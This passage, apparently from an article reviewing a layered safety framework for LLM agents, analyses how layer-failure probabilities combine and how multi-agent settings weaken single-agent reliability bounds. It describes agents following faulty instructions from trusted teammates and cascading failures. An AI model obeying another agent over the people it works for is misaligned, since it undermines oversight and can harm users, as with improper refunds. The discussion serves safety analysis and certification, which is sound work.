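| multiply conditional probabilities | 0.857 | exact in principle, but with inconsistent inputs |

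The last rule, which Bensalem and colleagues recommend, multiplies the probability that the first layer holds, the probability that the second holds if the first does, and the probability that the third holds if both do. The formula is correct, and in their example it gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. Two exact formulas can't give different answers for the same robot, so the inputs are inconsistent. If the first two layers fail together with probability 0.02, they both hold with probability 0.87, and the second factor should be 0.87 / 0.95, or about 0.916, instead of 0.94.

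The numbers are only illustrative, and these mistakes don't affect the argument for layers, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the second rule for certification. In practice, each input would also need an interval. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating these probabilities from dependent steps as an open problem, and note that layers relying on the same language model can fail together.

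### Agents that work with other agents

Bensalem and colleagues limit their framework to single agents because its first layer checks a person's instructions but not messages from other agents. Such messages can corrupt an agent's reasoning even if no single instruction is openly malicious. For example, an agent may follow faulty instructions because it trusts the teammate that sent them, or it may form a false belief by combining several pieces of true information. They suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person, and regard this as the most important extension of their framework once the problems for single agents are solved.

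A bound from tests on a single agent may not hold for the same agent in a team. Suppose a refund assistant works alone in 300 independent test runs and never pays an improper refund, which gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on its failure rate. If ten of these assistants work side by side without influencing one another, the chance that at least one fails is at most 12%, by the union bound.

Influence among the assistants matters most for how many of them fail. If the ten assistants act independently, the chance that five or more fail is less than one in ten million. If one assistant's mistake can lead most of the others to make the same one, the chance of five or more failures could be close to the chance that any assistant fails.

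A specification can allow for this in two ways. It can record in the state whether the agent has received messages from other agents, and give a separate interval for agents that have. Or it can assume that teammates send only accurate information and authorised instructions. The low bound then holds only while someone ensures that the assumption is true. Either way, the specification has to state which other agents were present in the tests behind the bound and how they behaved.
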